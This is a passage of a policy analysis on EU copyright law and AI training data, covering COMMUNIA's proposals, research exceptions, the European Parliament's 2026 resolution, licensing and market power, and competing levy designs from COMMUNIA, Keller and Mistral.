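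The public AI argument for Article 3 depends on how much weaker models become without copyrighted web pages. Drabczyk and Tarkowski consider web crawls the only source large enough for capable models, and Pleias accepts that a fully open model may be less capable. Models trained without those pages probably are weaker, especially in languages with little open text, but nobody in this debate has measured the difference by comparing models that differ only in their training data. There are also obstacles besides copyright. Interviewees complained about administrative requirements, and Slovene would be short of text under any copyright law.

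### The changes COMMUNIA proposes

The Commission asked for evidence on copyright reform in May 2026, and Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of creators' organisations, expects a legislative initiative in the first quarter of 2027. COMMUNIA used the study to support its requests.

According to *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (Nobre, 2026), Italy has already met one of them, an explicit statement that training counts as mining, because its mining rules expressly cover the development of AI models, including generative ones. Confirming that open release is compatible with Article 3 would remove the reason that PLLuM and SOOFI gave for using Article 4. It would do less for teams that honour opt-outs to protect their reputation. OpenEuroLLM already assumes that Article 3 applies and leaves out reserved works anyway. The climate repository's team cares about its reputation but also fears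 that someone might decide "we don't qualify for the exception", and a clearer law would remove only that fear.

COMMUNIA wants the same confirmation for datasets and describes it as a clarification. But its own president concludes that publishing copyrighted training texts requires permission, so this would change the law. It would also affect rightsholders more directly, because people can read a book in a published dataset instead of buying it. The study proposes a narrower right to share datasets for peer review, evaluation and validation. That is easier to justify, particularly if researchers consult the texts on a secure server.

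According to Nobre, national law already permits some sharing in every member state except Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, Greece, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden. The exceptions in the other twenty are for non-commercial research, and some allow sharing only with collaborators or reviewers. HPLT has research teams in Prague, Helsinki and Turku, so partners in one project can face different rules for the same files. Nobre warns that she relied on desk research and machine translations, without systematic checks by national experts.

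COMMUNIA's *Policy paper #23 for a general scientific research exception* (September 2025) proposed an exception to replace this patchwork. Every member state would have to let researchers copy and share all kinds of protected material, including software, as far as their research justified it. Rightsholders would receive no payment and could not override the exception by contract. In a joint project, the law of the coordinator's country would apply to all participants. COMMUNIA left changes to Article 3 for a later paper.

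Independent researchers could use the exception only for purposes that are not directly commercial. That condition would not apply if a research organisation or heritage institution was responsible for the work, alone or with others. COMMUNIA justifies this by saying that funders now often expect universities to work with companies, and that non-commercial conditions discourage such projects. But a company could then use the exception by sharing responsibility with just one university. The Directive's rule against privileged access would not stop a company that lacked decisive influence over the university.

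The general idea has support beyond COMMUNIA and its allies. EIFL (2026), which works with libraries, asked the Commission for a mandatory research exception. Sganga, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found flaws in both the older research exception and the mining rules in *An EU Copyright Framework for Research*, an opinion of the European Copyright Society. They too proposed a general exception.

COMMUNIA wants to protect institutions from damages if they reasonably believed they were acting lawfully, but not if they infringed intentionally or recklessly. Institutions that followed the opinions of a new European advisory body would be presumed to have acted in good faith. COMMUNIA takes the idea of this presumption from Senftleben, Szkalej and Valk's *Towards a Digital Knowledge Act* (2026), and it funded their research. Universities would have less to fear from an honest mistake, but an author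 harmed by that mistake might receive no compensation. A court could still order a university to stop copying, as the Munich court ordered the developer of a music model to do.

The study's last recommendation, a public training corpus, depends more on money and organisation than on new rights, and the proposed levy could pay for part of it. Planning has begun for one such corpus, a collection of public-domain books from European libraries. Open Future developed the original concept and then assessed it in *A feasibility study for a European Books Data Commons* (2026), which reports that the project is feasible and that a small pilot is the next step.

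Contracts may keep many of those books out. Libraries that let Google scan their collections often agreed to restrict commercial use of the scans by others. EU law generally limits such exclusivity to ten years but allows longer terms subject to review. COMMUNIA's *How could the Digital Omnibus save Public Domain books from exclusive arrangements?* (2026) proposes a fixed ten-year limit. Its estimate of two million affected books is based on the starting dates of known agreements.

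That estimate is uncertain because most of the contracts are secret. *Demonopolizing the European Public Domain* (2024) describes exclusivity periods of up to 15 years that would end by 2025 at the latest. If so, many of the books should already be free. But COMMUNIA says some early agreements have no end date. It suggests publishing the contracts as a further step, which would settle the question.

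Even a complete collection of public-domain books would contain little recent language. One interviewee said that OpenEuroLLM was "basically doomed for a long time" because it could not get enough national data. Slovenia has found one way to supply such data. The National and University Library first gave the GaMS team out-of-copyright texts, which made up 12.7% of the main stage of training for the 12-billion-parameter model. In June 2026, after two years of negotiation, the library agreed to open its digitised collection, including works still in copyright, for language-model development. The agreement relies partly on legal deposit, the rule that publishers must give the library copies of what they publish. In return, the developers must give the library the datasets they make from its collection, so it can offer them to other research projects.

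## The European Parliament's 2026 resolution: licensing, market power and a levy

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament recommended a licensing market in which AI companies would pay rightsholders for training on their works. This would involve licensing on a far larger scale than in Slovenia, where language-model developers spent two years negotiating with a single library. COMMUNIA had urged the committee that prepared the resolution to reject it. The association also wants commercial developers to pay, but through a levy.

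Parliament's resolution has no legal force, and the Commission does not have to act on it. It began as an own-initiative report, in which Parliament makes recommendations without a draft law to consider. Axel Voss, a German member who had helped shape the CDSM Directive, wrote the report's first draft for the legal affairs committee in July 2025.

### From Voss's draft to the adopted text

Voss wrote that the mining exceptions did not cover the training of generative models. He proposed either adding a new exception or widening Article 4. Paul Keller pointed out in Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025) that both options would have had essentially the same structure as the existing rule, which requires lawful access and lets rightsholders opt out.

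Voss's proposals on payment and proof were more radical. Until a reform took effect, generative AI companies would pay a flat 5 to 7% of their global revenue. Developers would also have to list every protected work they had used. If they did not, a court would have to presume that they had trained on a claimant's work, even if they offered evidence to the contrary.

Committee members tabled 370 amendments, according to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the current state of the INI on Copyright*. The final text, the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), is milder on most points but adds a passage about the press.

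| | Voss's draft, July 2025 | Resolution, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the mining exceptions cover training? | Not at present | The law has "ambiguities" that need swift clarification |
| Payment before a reform | 5 to 7% of global revenue | The Commission should look for a way to pay for past uses, but not through a flat-rate global licence |
| Disclosure | Itemised list of protected works | Itemised list of protected works |
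| Presumption of use if disclosure is incomplete | Irrebuttable | Rebuttable |
| News publishers | No comparable passage | Full control over training through an opt-out; express consent for other AI uses |

Writing for COMMUNIA, Nobre and Nielbock welcomed the draft's proposals for standard opt-outs and a central register. They called a presumption of use "a reasonable demand", provided something other than a missing list triggered it. But they objected to the claim that training fell outside the exceptions, because it would cast doubt on scientific research as well.

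By January 2026 the negotiators had dropped that claim and made the presumption rebuttable. In *INI on copyright and generative AI*, COMMUNIA considered these changes improvements but still recommended rejection. It objected to the remaining reference to ambiguities, the itemised lists and the passage on the press.

COMMUNIA calls itemised lists "unimplementable" because training datasets are so large and varied. The objection is fair for a list of works, since a developer often cannot tell which downloaded texts are in copyright. But the developer could publish the addresses of the pages it downloaded, and copyright owners could look for their own sites.

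In 2023, COMMUNIA itself asked developers to disclose all their training material as far as was reasonable. Nobre and Nielbock argued in 2025 that the AI Act already dealt with training data, and asked instead for public commitments on compliance with opt-outs. Such commitments would help authors less than disclosure, since they would still not know whether their work was in the data. Keller was more critical of the AI Act and expected its template for training summaries to be "woefully inadequate".

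COMMUNIA objected mainly that Parliament would give news publishers "full control" over AI training and require their explicit consent, which could take news out of the text and data mining exceptions altogether. The adopted wording is narrower. It bases publishers' control over training on "a robust and functioning possibility to exclude such use", which describes an opt-out, and requires express consent only for uses beyond training, such as a chatbot retrieving an article to answer a question.

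COMMUNIA is right that Parliament suggested extending publishers' rights to those further uses. Even that change might be small, since Advocate General Szpunar treats such retrieval as an online use under press publishers' existing right. After the committee vote, COMMUNIA acknowledged in another post, *INI on copyright and generative AI*, that some committee members had not intended to propose a new exclusive right.

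COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* called the outcome disappointing and the text incoherent, but said that Parliament now recognised that the mining exceptions apply to AI training. Keller drew the same conclusion in Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026). Both overstate what Parliament said. It listed the lawfulness of training among the key legal questions and asked for clarification. Its complaint that AI companies ignore opt-outs from mining implies that the exceptions apply, but Parliament never said so directly.

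Parliament's paragraph on research matters more for open release. In it, Parliament asks the Commission not to restrict scientific research by research organisations and heritage institutions, a request Keller welcomed. Parliament also asks that commercial exploitation of the results remain unrestricted, "provided that adequate authorisations have been obtained from rights holders". Keller does not mention this condition in his analysis, although it could undermine his argument that a company can build a service on an openly released model without permission from the owners of the training texts. Parliament may have meant that the company does need permission, or only that everyone must obtain whatever authorisation existing law requires.

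### Would licensing favour the largest AI companies?

COMMUNIA makes only part of the argument that licensing concentrates market power. In its June 2026 submission, it said that legal uncertainty diverts public resources into licensing negotiations and risk management, while large commercial developers can absorb the risk. It blames the uncertainty rather than licensing itself, and does not argue directly, in the submission or in its posts on the resolution, that licensing-only rules would entrench the largest AI firms.

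Keller comes closer to that claim. In March 2026 he wrote that licensing markets mainly benefit the largest and best-organised rightsholders. In Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (November 2026), he added that deals are made between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders, which leaves out smaller AI developers. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* likewise describes individual agreements as viable only for well-capitalised companies. It cites a British Film Institute count of more than 79 such agreements between March 2023 and February 2025.

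The argument depends on fixed costs, which do not rise with the developer's size. To illustrate with invented prices, if each licence took €20,000 of legal and staff time to negotiate and a developer needed 500 of them, negotiations alone would cost €10 million. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company earning €10 billion, but a quarter of the budget of a €40 million public project, roughly the size of OpenEuroLLM. If ten collecting societies could license the same works, the negotiating cost would fall to €200,000, or 0.5% of the project's budget.

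So the calculation is an argument against individual but not collective licensing. Licence fees set as a percentage of revenue need not hurt small developers either. GPT-NL has agreed to share revenue with its data providers, which Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* calls a "levy by contract". But a contract cannot oblige the large commercial developers, who earn most of the money, to take part.

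Collective licences for training also remain "rare in the EU", according to the Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire on the Challenges facing Collective Management Organizations* (2025), which summarises replies from 24 member states. Most respondents said that AI developers were reluctant to negotiate. STIM, a Swedish music society, announced a collective AI licence in September 2025, but a voluntary scheme covers only the rightsholders who join it.

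Keller attributes the shortage of licences to the low legal risk of training on public content, which gives developers little reason to pay. This partly undermines his case against licensing, because if the general exception keeps the market small, the shortage is weak evidence of how well licensing would work under a stricter law.

Free training data would do little to weaken the largest companies. They could use the same data and would still have more computing power and engineers than a public project. In its submission *Refocusing the EU copyright framework on its core purposes* (2026), CCIA Europe, a trade association of large technology companies, also asks the EU to keep the general exception and reject mandatory licensing. It cites research in which training only on public-domain data halved performance in complex reasoning. But developers who had to buy licences could still train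 on recent works, so that figure does not measure the effect of a licensing rule.

This overlap does not discredit COMMUNIA's argument, and the two organisations disagree about the remedy. CCIA Europe opposes any presumption of use and says that copyright must not become "an industry subsidy". COMMUNIA accepts a rebuttable presumption and wants commercial AI to fund public institutions. But it is hard to see the general exception as a measure against concentration when the largest companies want to keep it. The research exception fits that purpose better because it gives public bodies a right that their commercial competitors lack.

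*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that bargaining could reduce concentration, because organised producers of information would create friction in the market. That is plausible if the producers can make the largest developers negotiate. But the same friction would hurt small developers more unless they got simpler terms or an exemption.

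### The case for licensing

Authors' societies are mainly concerned with consent and income. GESAC (2026), whose 32 member societies represent more than 1.2 million creators, told the Commission that AI companies use protected works on a massive scale and that the major global ones refuse to cooperate. It wants the law to presume that a company used a work if the company refuses to cooperate or fails to disclose enough detail. The company could then rebut the presumption using its own records. This division of the burden of proof is reasonable, since a songwriter cannot inspect a company's training data.

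GESAC agrees with Keller that the few existing licences are concentrated among major rightsholders and global AI companies, but disagrees about the solution. It wants legislation that would make licensing work for everyone else. It also cites forecasts, from studies linked to authors' societies, that AI could reduce music creators' income by 24% to 28%, in some countries as early as 2028. Most collecting societies whose replies the Council summarised in 2025 had not yet seen a clear drop in revenue, though they expected one.

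GESAC would also leave the research exception as it is, and prefers collective licences where researchers need wider access. A team that wanted to share a dataset of copyrighted texts would have to negotiate a licence. The societies' concern about lost income is stronger for shared datasets than for analysis that stays inside a university.

The UK's House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) also argues for licensing. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026), the committee called for a "licensing-first" approach and asked the government to rule out a commercial mining exception with an opt-out. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026) adds that the committee did not consider UK copyright law outdated and blamed the threat to creators on widespread unlicensed use and a lack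 of transparency.

The committee was advising a government that was considering a new exception. Its advice is harder to apply in the EU, which already has such an exception, because a licensing-first policy would withdraw a permission that developers rely on. The committee's report is therefore stronger evidence that legislators can reasonably choose licensing than that the EU should switch to it.

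### The proposed levies

A levy would replace separate negotiations with a single charge. Keller's *Beyond AI and copyright* proposed one on commercial AI systems in June 2025. In March 2026 he argued for basing the levy on revenue from deployed services, because the value of the training data becomes visible only when a product reaches the market. Ten days later Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI developer Mistral, also proposed a levy. COMMUNIA proposed one in June, and Keller published a more detailed design in November.

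| | COMMUNIA, June 2026 | Keller, November 2026 | Mistral, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies that deploy commercial AI in the EU, if it was trained on publicly available information | Companies that sell access to such models in the EU | Companies that supply AI models commercially in Europe |
| Who receives the money | Heritage institutions, scientific repositories, public-interest knowledge projects and public-interest AI | Mostly creators and other rightsholders, with a fixed share for heritage institutions, open knowledge projects and public service media | New content and Europe's cultural sectors |
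| Rate | Not specified | An unspecified percentage of EU revenue | 1 to 1.5% of revenue |
| Effect on commercial training | None proposed | Opt-outs would no longer apply to publicly available content | Protection from liability for training on material accessible on the web |

COMMUNIA justifies its information ecosystem fund by pointing to the costs that AI companies impose on institutions that earn nothing from licences. Its main example is Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, which has had to invest in extra infrastructure and now blocks or slows billions of automated requests. This is a good reason for AI companies to contribute, although a charge on revenue would not reflect how much traffic each company causes. COMMUNIA does not say who would run the fund or how it would divide the money.

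COMMUNIA's list of beneficiaries is open-ended but does not mention authors. The novelist who opted out and then found her books in a commercial model's training data might receive nothing from COMMUNIA's fund. Keller's November design would give her a claim to payment that she could not sign away and that a collecting society would manage. It also reserves a share for authors and performers, so publishers could not take everything.

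In exchange, Keller would end the Article 4 opt-out for publicly available content. He is president of COMMUNIA, which has defended that opt-out since 2023 and did not ask for its removal in June. Rightsholders could keep their work out of commercial training only by putting it behind a paywall or another access control. That might suit a newspaper with subscribers, but an illustrator who needs a public portfolio to find clients would have to choose between staying visible and refusing AI training.

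Keller's design has clear advantages for public AI. Research would be exempt, as would developing a model and releasing it openly. A company would owe the levy only once it supplied such a model commercially. Small developers would not have to negotiate hundreds of licences, and public projects that now use the general exception would no longer have to search web pages for opt-outs. Keller has not settled exactly where to draw the line for open models, how to count a model's use inside another product, or how large each recipient's share should be.

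Parliament's resolution gives Keller's plan little support. It mentions the sustainability of the public information ecosystem, which Keller considers politically significant. But Parliament also says developers must respect a rightsholder's refusal, and it opposes a global training licence in return for a flat-rate payment. Keller proposes a statutory claim instead of a licence, but the result would be similar for rightsholders because one percentage charge would cover everyone's work.

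The loss of consent also creates a legal risk under the three-step test. Wolters Kluwer's commentary on collective licensing warns that a compulsory scheme may be disproportionate, however much it pays, if authors cannot refuse objectionable uses. Keller can answer that access controls preserve some choice and that payment reduces the prejudice to rightsholders. That answer is more convincing for works that people normally buy than for works whose authors depend on open access.

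Mistral's proposal gives the least detail about what creators would gain. AFP quoted the company's external affairs chief as suggesting 1 to 1.5% of revenue, while Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) cited a report of 1 to 5%. The amount a company pays depends as much on which revenue is counted as on the rate. Voss's interim charge would have cost a hypothetical company that earns €10 billion worldwide, including €2 billion in Europe, €500 million to €700 million a year. Mistral's lower range would cost it €20 million to €30 million if only European revenue counted.

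Mistral also has an interest in the outcome, because it would gain protection from copyright claims over its training. A month before Mensch's proposal, the French news site Mediapart had accused the company of training on works such as *Harry Potter*. Mistral replied that it respects opt-outs but popular works are hard to exclude completely because so many copies circulate online. Keller consulted Mistral and Black Forest Labs, another AI developer, on his November design, though Open Future takes sole responsibility for it.

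Rightsholders are divided on Mistral's idea. *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture* (Torregano, 2026) reports that Sacem, the French music authors' society, cautiously welcomed it, while producers called for voluntary licences to protect their rights. An author who would never get an individual deal may prefer a guaranteed payment, but a record company that can negotiate its own terms has more to lose.

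### The Commission's autumn consultation

The Commission has said it wants to improve creators' pay and give generative AI companies easier access to copyrighted content. It opened a targeted consultation on 29 September 2026, with a deadline of 3 November. According to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026), the consultation covered AI, scientific research, live-event piracy, and payments to music performers and producers.

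COMMUNIA does not appear to have published a reply, so its June submission remains its most recent detailed position. Open Future contributed Keller's levy design. In *Key Issues* (2026), Creative Commons, the organisation behind widely used open licences, asked for a different combination: a broader research exception, a right to share research datasets, an EU registry of opt-outs and a fund paid for by a levy.

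Creative Commons specified that its levy should come with "no remuneration right", whereas Keller's would give creators one. Creative Commons' registry would also have little purpose under Keller's plan, which abolishes the opt-out for public content. COMMUNIA's closest allies agree that commercial AI companies should pay into a common fund, but disagree on whether individual creators should have a claim to the money or keep the right to opt out. The Commission had not published a legislative proposal by early December 2026.
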